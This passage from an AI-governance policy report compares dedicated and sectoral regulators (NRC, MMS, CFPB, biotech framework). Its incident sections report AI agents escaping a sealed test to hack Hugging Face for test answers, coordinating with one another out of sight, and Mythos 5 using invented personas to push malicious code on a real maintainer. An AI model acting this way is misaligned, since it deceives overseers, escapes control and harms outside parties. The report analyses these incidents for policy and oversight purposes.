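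The evaluations therefore compare specialist bodies alone with specialist bodies plus integration. They do not show what would have happened if governments had abolished their environment ministries and relied on farm and transport officials. The weak results also do not prove that stronger environment ministries would have done better, since governments turned to integration partly because those ministries had struggled to deal with causes of environmental damage that lay in other sectors.

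Specialists also deserve some of the credit for the successes. The Commission could make regional funding depend on the Habitats Directive only because environmental lawmakers had already written it. Transport ministers had useful indicators partly because the European Environment Agency had worked on them, and Sweden's environmental agency found out how little the other agencies had done. Without the specialist bodies, departments would have had fewer standards to apply, and fewer people could have noticed when departments ignored them.

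European governments already had pollution laws and environment ministries when they gave other ministries environmental duties. Leaving frontier AI to sectoral regulators alone would be more extreme, because they would have neither an equivalent law nor a specialist body to build on. Britain's present arrangement is less extreme because AISI can supply expertise, but AISI has no law to enforce. The EU's AI Office is closer to the environmental model because it is a specialist body with its own rules to enforce.

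Millions of farmers, drivers and factories damage the environment, and many departments influence what they do, so an environment ministry has to work through others. But only a small number of companies train frontier models, so a dedicated AI regulator could inspect those companies itself, without first persuading the health or transport ministry to care. It would need other ministries' help mainly once hospitals, banks and railways start using the models.

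## How have dedicated safety regulators performed?

Nobody can build or run a commercial nuclear reactor in the United States without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which also keeps its own inspectors at every operating plant. Some people want a similar system for frontier AI. Dedicated regulators have usually paid more attention to their hazard than the agencies that had the job before them. But the NRC missed a serious warning in its early years, and critics blame it for making new reactors slow and expensive to build. The offshore oil safety bureau that the government created after the Deepwater Horizon disaster lasted less than 15 years. In 2025, a new administration stopped most of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's work within weeks.

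### Why Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission

A 1954 law required the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to encourage a nuclear power industry and protect the public from it. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's history, a growing number of critics in the 1960s thought the AEC's rules were too weak on radiation, reactor safety, plant locations and the environment. By 1974 the criticism was so fierce that Congress decided to break up the agency. Both supporters and critics of nuclear power wanted separate agencies to promote and regulate the industry.

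As well as improving safety, the government wanted to create an agency for energy research after the oil embargo of 1973, and the Senate Committee on Government Operations' *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974) listed more efficient management as a purpose of the bill. President Ford signed the act in October 1974. Wellock and Boyle (2025), historians at the NRC and the Energy Department, record that the two successor agencies opened on 19 January 1975. They were the NRC and an agency that took over research and development and later became part of the Department of Energy.

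The NRC does all five of the regulatory jobs described earlier, and it can order a plant to shut down. Since the late 1970s, it has had resident inspectors who work full time at the plants. They can enter the control room, read maintenance records and watch safety tests, and they report to the NRC rather than to the plant's managers. The NRC limits how long an inspector can stay at one plant to keep inspectors from becoming too close to the people they inspect.

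### The NRC's safety record

The NRC had its first major failure four years after it was founded. In September 1977, a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water, but realised their mistake in time. The NRC knew about the incident but did not adequately warn other plants. In March 1979, a similar valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Its operators made much the same mistake, and about half of the reactor's core melted.

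A presidential commission led by John Kemeny found that the NRC had concentrated on licensing new plants and given too little attention to those already running. It also thought that some of the AEC's promotional attitude had survived in the new agency, much of whose staff had come from the AEC.

The NRC then tightened its requirements for training, control rooms and emergency plans. No American commercial reactor has melted down since, and radiation from these reactors is not known to have killed any member of the public. The worst near miss came in 2002, again at Davis-Besse, where workers found that acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's steel lid and left only a thin lining. NRC staff had suspected cracks and drafted an order to shut the plant by the end of 2001, but then let it run until February. Safety was the NRC's only mission, yet its inspector general found that the cost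 to the owner had influenced this decision.

This is a good record, but it doesn't prove that splitting the AEC made reactors safer. Serious accidents are so rare that a few decades without one are weak evidence of the effect of a reorganisation. There were no known public deaths from commercial reactors under the AEC either. Companies also had their own reasons to improve. The Three Mile Island accident ruined a reactor that had been in commercial service for about three months, and the industry responded by creating the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, whose experts inspect member companies' plants. Its contribution is difficult to separate from the NRC's.

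### Did the NRC make reactors too slow and costly?

Utilities had ordered almost all of the reactors now running in the United States before the NRC opened. Critics blame the regulator for the lack of newer ones, pointing to its incentives as much as to any particular rule. The NRC would be blamed for approving a reactor that later melted down, but few people notice if it delays a safe one for five years, even though a coal plant may run in the meantime and its smoke may kill people. The NRC has no duty to count those deaths. Over-caution of this kind is a natural result of specialisation, because a body with one mission gets the blame for one type of error.

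The NRC's approval process is expensive. NuScale, which designs small reactors, has said it spent more than $500 million and two million hours of labour on its application for approval of its first design. It applied at the end of 2016 and received final certification in January 2023. The NRC charges applicants by the hour for its staff's time, so a longer review costs more.

The NRC's defenders reply that other problems have mattered more. Utilities began cancelling reactors in the 1970s, when growth in electricity demand slowed and borrowing became expensive. More recently, most of the delay to two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia came after the NRC had licensed them. Their owners applied for a licence in 2008 and got it in 2012, but the reactors did not start commercial operation until 2023 and 2024. The cost more than doubled, to over $30 billion. Builders had started with an incomplete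 design and little recent experience, and the main contractor went bankrupt. NuScale's first customers abandoned their project in 2023, after the NRC had approved the company's reactor design, because the expected price of the power had risen.

Neither side can fully separate the costs of regulation from the costs of construction. When a rule requires more paperwork for each weld, the expense is recorded as engineering and supervision, and builders may hesitate to correct a design if they need the NRC's permission. In a 2020 article, Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues found that indirect expenses such as engineering and supervision caused most of the increase in reactor construction costs between 1976 and 1987. Safety rules and poor management each explain some of the rise in these expenses. The NRC has probably been too cautious about new designs, but over-caution is a much less convincing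 explanation for the whole industry's decline.

Congress and the President have both acted on the charge. In the ADVANCE Act of July 2024, Congress told the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that its regulation does not unnecessarily limit nuclear power. The act also led to much lower hourly fees for developers of advanced reactors. In May 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months, reconsider its radiation standards and finish overhauling its rules by November 2026. He dismissed one of its commissioners the next month.

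There are signs that NRC reviews are getting faster. In December 2025 the NRC finished its safety evaluation of a reactor that TerraPower plans to build in Wyoming, taking about 18 months instead of the planned 27. This supports the critics' claim that reviews could be faster, but it will take many years to learn whether faster reviews keep reactors as safe. The reforms also bring back a little of the AEC's double mission, since the regulator must again consider the industry's growth.

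Japan separated the regulation of nuclear power from its promotion much later. When the Fukushima reactors melted down in March 2011, the nuclear safety agency belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. Critics blamed the disaster partly on this arrangement, and within months the government announced that it would move nuclear oversight to the Environment Ministry (Carrigan, *Structured to Fail*, 2012). A new regulator opened in 2012 with much stricter standards. Every Japanese reactor was idle for long periods after the accident, and many never restarted. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) estimates that the resulting rise in electricity prices led people to use less heating, which killed more people than the accident had. Local politicians and courts also kept reactors closed, so the new regulator deserves only part of the blame.

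### The Minerals Management Service and Deepwater Horizon

The Minerals Management Service (MMS), which the US Interior Department created in 1982, had a similar double mission in offshore oil. It leased areas of seabed to oil companies and collected the government's share of the revenue, but it also reviewed drilling plans, inspected rigs and enforced safety rules. On 20 April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers. More than four million barrels of oil escaped.

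The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling traced the immediate causes to mistakes by three companies: BP, Halliburton and Transocean. It also blamed the regulator, the Minerals Management Service (MMS). The law required MMS both to develop offshore resources quickly and to protect people and the environment, but gave it little guidance on how to balance the two. Demand for revenue and pressure from industry pushed MMS towards development. The commission wrote that the agency had a "built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling" from its creation, as quoted in Safety+Health's *Blame to go around*.

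The inquiry gave examples of the harm. Over several administrations, MMS tried to require companies to manage all their hazards under one documented safety system. Industry resisted, and MMS adopted the rule only in September 2010, five months after the explosion. MMS also proposed collecting more data on accidents, but dropped the plan after the White House budget office sided with companies that had complained about the cost. As a result, no law required companies to report near misses or uncontrolled releases of oil and gas. Among comparable countries, the United States had the highest reported rate of offshore drilling deaths but the lowest reporting of injuries, which suggests that companies left many injuries unreported.

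MMS also lacked money and expertise. Bob Graham, who co-chaired the inquiry, said the regulators were "consistently outmatched" (KUNC, 2011). The inquiry wanted Interior to pay enough to attract better technical staff. Reorganising the agency would not have brought in these people by itself.

Interior broke up MMS in two steps. In October 2010 it moved revenue collection to a separate office. A year later it gave leasing to the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management and safety to the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement. The inquiry thought the planned split was a significant improvement but did not go far enough, because the safety bureau would still belong to a department with an interest in production. It wanted Congress to create an independent safety agency within Interior, but Congress never did.

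The new safety bureau had more inspectors and stronger rules, but its performance was mixed. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the bureau's restructuring had not fixed long-standing weaknesses in its oversight. The United States has not had an offshore spill on the scale of Deepwater Horizon since 2010, but it had none in the previous 28 years under MMS either.

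### Did the combined mission cause the disaster?

Carrigan, who studied MMS for a doctorate at Harvard, thinks the usual explanation is too simple. His strongest argument is against the claim that collecting revenue made MMS careless about safety. Separate divisions did the two jobs, and the revenue division was based mainly in Colorado, far from the offices that inspected rigs in the Gulf. The offshore division also failed to give the revenue auditors production data they needed, which would be unlikely if it had been trying to raise revenue.

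The agency's funding does not fit the story well either. Carrigan found that when the revenue division's budget rose, the offshore division's budget tended to fall, so the two behaved more like rivals than partners. Critics complained that Congress let MMS pay for some of its offshore work with rent from oil leases. But Congress fixed the amount in advance, and the rent came only from leases that were not yet producing, so an agency trying to protect that income would have had a reason to approve fewer wells. The extra money also helped reverse years of cuts to the offshore safety budget.

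The worst known misconduct at the Minerals Management Service (MMS) involved revenue staff who accepted trips, meals and parties from oil companies. Inspectors at a district office in Louisiana also accepted gifts, but had largely stopped by 2007.

Leasing and safety were much closer together, and Carrigan accepts that combining them made it easier for MMS to neglect safety. He still puts most of the blame on politicians and the public. Congress gave serious attention to offshore regulation in hearings 21 times in the agency's first 13 years, but only once in the next 15. Between 1996 and 2009 the safety budget grew by 2.3 percent a year, while the budgets for leasing and for assessing oil reserves each grew by 3.7 percent. A 2006 law required MMS to offer 8.3 million acres for drilling within a year. In Gallup polls, Americans preferred protecting the environment to economic growth by almost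 four to one in 1991, but by early 2010 slightly more preferred growth.

The inquiry's evidence partly supports Carrigan's argument that a separate safety agency would have faced the same Congress and voters, since MMS had wanted to collect better accident data and the White House budget office had backed the companies that objected. But an agency whose only job was safety might have complained more loudly, and Congress would have found it harder to cut its budget quietly. Carrigan's history shows that the combined mission was not enough to explain the disaster, but the combination may still have contributed to it.

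He also explains why Interior combined the jobs. Before 1982, two agencies shared responsibility for leasing and overseeing the seabed. They duplicated some tasks and overlooked others, and one of them, a scientific agency, had neglected to collect royalties. Interior created MMS to solve these problems, and MMS was later split to solve a different one. The people who decide where a company may drill need to know what the safety inspectors have found, and every division between agencies makes that information harder to share.

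### Interior puts the offshore agencies back together

The Interior Department used this argument when it reversed most of the reform. On 10 July 2026, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum signed an order that merged the leasing and safety bureaus into a new Marine Minerals Administration. The order, *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, says the two bureaus had duplicate executives, computer systems and support staff and spent too much effort coordinating with each other. Revenue collection remains separate. The order also keeps the safety rules the department adopted after 2010 and directs the new agency's head to modernise inspections and report on progress within a year.

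The order maintains that reviews of Deepwater Horizon mainly blamed companies' operations, not the structure of MMS. This is true of the immediate causes, but the inquiry also criticized the structure at length. The merger also has aims beyond safety. The department expected it to speed up drilling permits, according to Newsday (2026), and the order says it will help achieve the administration's goal of "energy dominance".

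The industry's early reactions to the merger were largely positive (Offshore, *US Department of Interior to place BSEE, BOEM under new Marine Minerals*). Democrats in Congress asked the Government Accountability Office to investigate whether Interior was "collapsing the firewall" between developing resources and overseeing safety (Northey and Stevenson, 2026, *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*). Former investigators of the earlier regulatory failures warned that the merger could harm safety and environmental oversight (Stevenson, 2026, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*). By late August the new agency's acting head was about to leave for Halliburton, one of the companies the 2011 inquiry had blamed (Patteson, 2026, *Trump’s head of offshore leasing leaving for Halliburton*).

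Congress did not need to vote to combine the bureaus, because an interior secretary had separated them by order and a later secretary could reverse that the same way. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has lasted more than 50 years partly because a statute created it.

### Do agencies with one mission do better?

Three or four famous failures can mislead, because nobody investigates the combined agencies that do their work without incident. Carrigan therefore compared 144 federal agencies, using ratings from the White House budget office, which assessed almost every federal programme between 2002 and 2008 under President George W. Bush. Each assessment included a score from 0 to 100 for how far the programme had achieved its goals. Carrigan averaged these scores for each agency, giving larger programmes more weight. He then divided the agencies into those that only regulated, those that did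 not regulate, and those that combined regulation with other work.

| Type of agency | Number | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation only | 11 | 63.3 |
| No regulation | 95 | 56.2 |
| Regulation and other work | 38 | 47.9 |

The agencies with mixed missions scored about 9 points lower than the others. The gap hardly changed when Carrigan compared agencies within the same department and accounted for budget size. Most other combinations of work, such as research with grants, had no clear effect, so having more than one task does not by itself explain the lower scores.

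The mixed agencies seem to have done both jobs somewhat badly, averaging 49.0 for regulation and 48.2 for everything else. This does not fit the usual account of dilution, in which agencies sacrifice regulation to their other work, which would have lowered their regulatory scores most. Carrigan tested whether confusion was the cause, using a survey that asked federal employees whether they knew how their work related to their agency's goals. Confusion explained some, but not most, of the mixed agencies' lower scores. He suspects that the need to coordinate tasks with conflicting aims explains some of the rest.

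These scores deserve only limited weight. The group most relevant to AI has only 11 agencies. They outscored the mixed agencies by about 15 points, but with so small a group, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 point to about 30. White House officials gave the scores, and agencies with a conservative reputation got noticeably higher ones. An agency could also score well by meeting easy goals. Congress may also give mixed missions to agencies whose work is already harder. Carrigan concludes that combining missions usually goes with worse performance but can still be better than dividing tasks that depend on each other.

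Biber (2009), a law professor at Berkeley, argues in *Too Many Things to Do* that agencies neglect a goal when it interferes with their main goal and outsiders cannot easily measure it. An agency can do this without being lazy or captured, because its managers work on what Congress can see.

Offshore drilling fits the theory well. It was easy to count the leases MMS sold and the barrels companies produced, but impossible to count the explosions that careful inspectors had prevented, and without reports of near misses there was not even a rough substitute. The safety of a frontier model is at least as hard to measure. A ministry that had to both promote the AI industry and keep it safe could announce new investment every month, but it would have little to show for preventing a catastrophe.

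Biber considers several remedies besides splitting the agency, which he warns is often impractical because the goals are so closely connected. Congress can make the decision itself, although it has little time for such work. It can require the agency to find better ways to measure the neglected goal. It can also have a second agency monitor the first. The second agency may only be able to comment, which takes little effort but is easy to ignore, or it may be able to block decisions. The Fish and Wildlife Service has something close to this power when another agency's plans threaten an endangered species. A veto protects the neglected goal much better than comments do, but it also leads to delay and lawsuits.

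### Consumer finance before 2010

American banking regulators treated consumer protection as Biber's theory predicts. Before 2010 the job was split among the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, the Office of Thrift Supervision and several others. Their main task was to keep banks solvent, which they could measure by profits and capital. A misleading mortgage could raise a bank's profits for years before it ruined the borrower.

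The Federal Reserve was the clearest example of neglect. In 1994 Congress gave it the power to ban unfair mortgage practices by any lender, but it did not issue broad rules under this power until July 2008, after the housing market had collapsed. Many subprime loans also came from nonbank mortgage companies that federal bank examiners did not routinely visit, so the failure involved a gap in oversight as well as dilution.

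The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 moved most of these powers to a new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The bureau could write rules, sue companies, and examine large banks and many nonbank lenders. It was formally part of the Federal Reserve but had its own director, appointed by the President. Its budget was $356 million just over a year after its creation, according to Carrigan.

### What the Bureau achieved and what it cost

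The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau moved much faster than its predecessors. In January 2013 it issued detailed rules requiring lenders to check that borrowers could afford their mortgages, as the Dodd-Frank Act had instructed. It also built a public database of complaints. By early 2025 it counted about $21 billion in refunds, cancelled debts and other relief for consumers. In 2022 it ordered Wells Fargo to pay $3.7 billion, about $2 billion of it to customers, for mishandling car loans, mortgages and bank accounts.

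These totals are the Bureau's own, and they measure what it did after companies had harmed people. They do not show how much harm it prevented, or what the old regulators would have done with the same new laws after the financial crisis. The Bureau could also miss misconduct. Wells Fargo employees had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission. The Los Angeles Times exposed the sales pressure on them in 2013, but the Bureau did not fine the bank until 2016. The bank's older regulator did worse, because it knew of hundreds of complaints from employees in 2010 and did not follow them up properly.

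The mortgage rules had drawbacks as well. In *Regulating Household Leverage* (2020), Anthony DeFusco, Stephanie Johnson and John Mondragon studied large mortgages to borrowers with high debts, which the rules made legally riskier for lenders. About 15 percent of these loans disappeared, and the rest became slightly more expensive. The researchers estimated that the same restriction would have prevented few defaults if introduced before the crisis. They looked at only one part of the rules and one part of the market, but critics see the same kind of problem at the NRC, where a regulator stops some useful activity along with the harmful activity and gets credit mainly for preventing harm.

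### How one appointment stopped the Bureau's work

Congress tried to protect the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau from politics. The President could dismiss its director only for good cause, and the Federal Reserve funded it, so it did not depend on an annual vote in Congress. Opponents thought this made it unaccountable. In 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that the President could dismiss the director at will, but in 2024 it upheld the funding arrangement.

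The first ruling mattered more. In February 2025, President Trump dismissed the director, and the acting replacement, Russell Vought, told employees to stop nearly all their work. The Bureau dropped many of its lawsuits and planned to cut its examinations by half. In April it tried to dismiss about 1,500 of its 1,700 employees, but the courts stopped it. In July, Congress cut the maximum the Bureau could draw from the Federal Reserve by almost half.

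The old arrangement had protected consumers poorly. The Bureau did better, but it was much easier to stop. One official could not have shut down the old arrangement, because its duties were spread over several agencies with different leaders and terms of office. Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, however, existing agencies would give less protection against such a shutdown than they did in 2010.

The Bureau's rules were harder to remove. An acting director can stop enforcing a rule in a day, but repealing it normally takes a formal process that opponents can challenge in court. Dodd-Frank also lets state attorneys general enforce much of federal consumer finance law, so companies still had some reason to obey it.

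## Which frontier AI risks would existing regulators miss?

Existing regulators are most likely to miss dangers that arise before a model reaches the hospital, bank or power station they oversee. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during an internal test. No American or British regulator was responsible for checking beforehand that such tests were safe. Existing agencies are much better at handling AI products that misread scans or unfairly refuse loans.

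### Medical and lending errors

In the United States, a company usually needs the FDA's permission before it sells software that looks for tumours in scans. The FDA must by law review the product, can refuse it, and has reviewers who understand how a missed tumour can harm a patient. By the middle of 2025, it had authorised more than 1,000 medical devices that use AI. Since the 1970s, American lenders have had to give rejected applicants specific reasons, and using a complicated model does not exempt them. Bank examiners can also inspect loan files and compare decisions on similar applicants.

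These regulators can tell that a model turns away reliable borrowers without knowing how its developer trained it. The harm is familiar, the law already makes a particular company responsible for it, and patients or customers often complain.

Some errors still get past existing regulators. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues tested a tool that hundreds of American hospitals used to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. At the University of Michigan's hospital, it missed two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis, although it raised alerts for 18 percent of all patients. The FDA had not reviewed the tool. In 2022 the agency said it regards such software as a medical device, so it could review such tools without a new law.

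### Biological and chemical weapons

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the US Department of Agriculture register and inspect laboratories that hold the most dangerous pathogens and toxins. Neither agency has authority over an AI model that helps someone outside those laboratories. The Department of Homeland Security used to oversee security at plants with dangerous chemicals, but Congress let that programme lapse in July 2023.

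A reasonable argument for relying on agencies like these is that a would-be attacker needs materials and equipment as well as advice, and controls on materials work whether the advice came from a model, a textbook or a former colleague. But many ingredients have ordinary uses, which makes them hard to restrict, and screening of orders by American companies that make DNA has mostly been voluntary. If models give better advice, these controls will have to stop more attempts.

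Health agencies understand pathogens, and CAISI and AISI know how to test models, but none of them can delay a release. The voluntary American review does not cover this risk. The Commerce Department could try export controls again, but someone would first have to find and report the danger.

### Cyberattack

Governments are much better prepared for cyberattacks. The NSA in the United States and the National Cyber Security Centre in Britain have some of the world's best specialists, and the NSA already tests models that developers submit. But neither agency has much power over developers. The British centre mostly gives advice, and an American developer can decline the NSA's review.

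The FBI can investigate crimes, but the main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires prosecutors to prove that someone knew the access was unauthorised. The law works when a criminal uses a model to rob a bank, but it works badly when a model breaks into a computer nobody told it to attack.

*The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes a report proposing that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American infrastructure, become the lead agency for the AI industry. The aim is to protect developers' models and data centres from attackers. CISA would need different powers to protect the public from the models.

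### Loss of control and models inside the developer

People lose control of a model when it pursues a goal in ways they did not authorise and cannot reliably stop. No sectoral regulator focuses on this risk. AISI studies it, but its reports are not binding.

The regulatory gap is widest for models that only the developer uses. Most safety law applies only once a company sells something, and an internal model may never reach a customer. Yet it can be more capable than anything on the market and run with fewer safeguards, particularly during tests. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) expect developers to be the earliest and most sophisticated users of their own models, and expect the gap between internal and public models to grow as companies use AI to speed up their research.

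California requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, but those summaries can only cover risks the developers have looked for.

| Risk | Existing agencies with a related duty | Power to act before harm | Relevant skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical error | FDA; Britain's medicines regulator | Strong for medical products | Strong in medicine, limited on frontier models |
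| Unfair lending | Bank and consumer finance regulators | Can examine lenders and order changes | Strong in finance, limited on frontier models |
| Help with biological or chemical weapons | Agencies that control pathogens and chemicals | Covers materials and laboratories, not models | Divided between biologists and model testers |
| Cyberattack | NSA, CISA and FBI; National Cyber Security Centre | Mostly voluntary | Strong |
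| Loss of human control | No sectoral regulator | None designed for it | Mainly at AISI and CAISI |
| Dangerous internal models | American states that receive reports | No power to approve or stop a test | Usually weak |

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a public platform for AI models and datasets. On 16 July 2026, it announced that an autonomous AI agent, a model that acts by itself over many steps, had breached its security. Five days later, OpenAI said its own models were responsible. During a test of their hacking ability, they escaped an environment that was supposed to be sealed, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test answers.

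OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained some private data as well as credentials for the company's messaging platform. They also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own research network. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release was mainly responsible. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already in public use, played a smaller part.

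OpenAI had a warning in late May, when an internal team noticed that agents were leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not understand how important this finding was, and the tests resumed. OpenAI's security monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face's announcement.

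OpenAI already had software that monitors models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but was not running it on these tests. In hindsight, the company estimates that the version in use by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. This suggests that an inspector could have prevented the intrusion with a fairly ordinary requirement to monitor dangerous tests as closely as other work.

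No existing American agency had the duty to make that demand. It is also doubtful whether OpenAI had to report the incident to one afterwards. California, New York and Illinois define a reportable "critical safety incident" in the same way, although only California's law was in force in July. Of the definition's four categories, which Arnold and Llerena examine, three require actual harm, from bodily injury up to mass death or $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking, not to provoke an escape, so the incident might meet the first condition. Arnold and Llerena think the increased risk of catastrophe would be the hardest part to prove. They object that officials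 often need a report to find out whether the conditions for requiring one exist.

The EU did better, though partly by luck. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the incident was reportable under EU law but that future ones may not be. OpenAI informed the AI Office, which later demanded details from OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in their security tests, as Stegmüller reported in *Hugging-Face-Hack*. But developers' duties under EU law begin when they put a model on the market, so an intrusion by unreleased models alone might not be covered.

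The EU's specialist regulator, the AI Office, can also miss an incident. When OpenAI agents took over a German wiki, outside researchers discovered it rather than OpenAI or the AI Office, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

### Could existing law have dealt with it?

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told the Senate that if you replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in accounts of the incident, they would read like a criminal indictment. But no employee ordered the intrusion, and Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, found lawyers divided about the legal consequences. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, would not bring a charge under current hacking law. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer specialising in AI, thinks only the first company could plausibly say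 it did not know its models might do this. Others suggested turning to the FTC or civil lawsuits.

The FBI declined to comment in July, according to *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026). In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened his own inquiry into OpenAI's decisions (*Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, Kapko, 2026). A senator can demand answers from a company and embarrass it, but he cannot inspect its next test.

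Defenders of existing agencies say the government has hardly tried using the law it has. At a House hearing in December, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a non-profit, urged the FTC to act more aggressively. He argued that people had designed the test, issued the credentials and set the objectives, so the law could require them to take reasonable care. *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026) also quotes a Republican congressman who doubts that a rule that took two or three years to write could keep up with the technology.

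Chilson's argument is a good answer to the claim that nobody can be blamed for what an AI agent does. If Hugging Face could sue successfully, other developers would have a financial reason to secure their tests. But courts usually act after someone has been harmed and found out who did it. Judges would also need experts to explain what counts as reasonable care when testing a model that hacks better than most of its supervisors.

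A new law would not necessarily have solved the problem either. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reports that the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that cites the incident as an example, would exempt events during structured testing from its reporting requirement.

### The attack during AISI's test

Later that month, AISI, a government evaluation body, had its own incident while testing whether models could retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 10 of 122 runs with seven models, agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

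In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real, publicly used software project. It used several invented people to pressure the project's volunteer maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm in the outside world, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

This incident is a point in favour of specialists. No sectoral regulator was likely to discover this behaviour, because none would have run the test. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of its security alert on 28 July, and a week later it published an account of what had happened.

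The incident also showed that specialists can overlook risks. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' protections against hacking, as was common in such tests. It admitted that it had not reconsidered the risk quickly enough as models improved. Some instructions were wrong, which led the agent to treat going beyond its limits as the only way to complete the task. AISI had no system designed to monitor the test as it ran, so it discovered the attack through general security monitoring. The agents had been active since 25 July.

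AISI and Anthropic each published further investigations in October. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 went beyond its task in nine of its 43 runs. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that when AISI's researchers recreated the situation in simulations, the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results.

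A regulator that only asked the model about its intentions could therefore have been reassured by its answers. Finding the problem took repeated experiments by people who knew how to build them. But AISI had no outside inspector to check its precautions before the test. It planned to have METR, a non-profit that evaluates models, review the incident afterwards.

### How biotechnology fell between three agencies

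The United States has divided oversight of a new technology among existing agencies before. In June 1986, President Reagan approved the Coordinated Framework for the Regulation of Biotechnology, described in the announcement as "a comprehensive regulatory policy" (Reagan Library, 1986). The framework relied on existing laws and assigned engineered organisms that might be plant pests to the USDA, pesticides and some microbes to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and food and medicines to the FDA.

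Officials had earlier proposed a board that could supervise and review the agencies' work. They settled for a committee that coordinated and advised, as Hoffmann (1989) recounts in *The Biotechnology Revolution and Its Regulatory Evolution*.

Some products did not fit the old categories. In 2003, a company began selling GloFish, aquarium fish engineered to be fluorescent. The FDA had authority over engineered animals but chose not to regulate these, since nobody would eat them and it saw no greater environmental threat from them than from ordinary aquarium fish. In 2011, the USDA decided that it could not regulate a lawn grass engineered to survive weedkiller, because its authority covered only plants with a link to plant pests and the developer had used no genetic material from any. If the developer had used such material, the USDA would have had to review the grass, though it might have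 spread in the same way.

Other products reached a regulator with the wrong expertise. The FDA spent about 20 years reviewing an engineered, fast-growing salmon under its rules for animal drugs. In 2020 a court ruled that the agency had not properly examined what would happen if the salmon escaped. The FDA also treated mosquitoes engineered to reduce wild populations as animal drugs until 2017, when it transferred responsibility for them to the EPA.

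StarLink maize was a different kind of regulatory failure. The EPA approved it in 1998 for animal feed but not for human food, because of unresolved questions about allergies. Farms and grain merchants did not keep it apart from other maize. In 2000 campaigners found it in taco shells, and food companies recalled hundreds of products. Each agency was responsible for a defined part of the problem, but nobody had made sure that the restriction would work in ordinary grain stores.

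Reviewers have described similar weaknesses for years. In *Preparing for Future Products of Biotechnology* (2017), the National Academies asked which agency, if any, would regulate products outside the existing categories, and warned that the number of new products could overwhelm the system. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB) says in *Simplify Regulation for American Biotechnology Companies* that no single federal body can settle overlapping jurisdictions or standardise duplicated procedures. Its January 2026 paper found a system "marked by regulatory gaps", as quoted in Mondaq's *NSCEB Paper Outlines Policy Options to Modernize Oversight of Biotechnology Products*.

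The government has been slow to fix the framework. It has made two updates since 1986, but the Breakthrough Institute's *Revisiting the U.S. Coordinated Framework for the Regulation of Biotechnology* says that calls for more substantial change have largely gone unanswered. The USDA rewrote its rules in 2020, and a court struck down the new rules in 2024. The Congressional Research Service (2026) was still explaining the consequences to Congress in March. The USDA planned to propose exempting plants and microbes that the EPA already regulates, but it missed its July 2026 target date, according to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell.

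The gaps did not lead to a disaster. In 2016 the National Academies found no solid evidence that food from engineered crops was less safe than other food. Much of the recent criticism, including the commission's, is that the agencies delay useful products. Dividing oversight of a technology among existing regulators can evidently keep it acceptably safe for a long time.

However, developers needed permission from at least one biotechnology regulator for many products, so officials saw those new organisms before they went on sale. Sectoral regulators have no comparable power over a frontier model. Unlike a grass seed, a frontier model can also be in use at a hospital and a power company on the day it is released.

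### When several regulators are better than one

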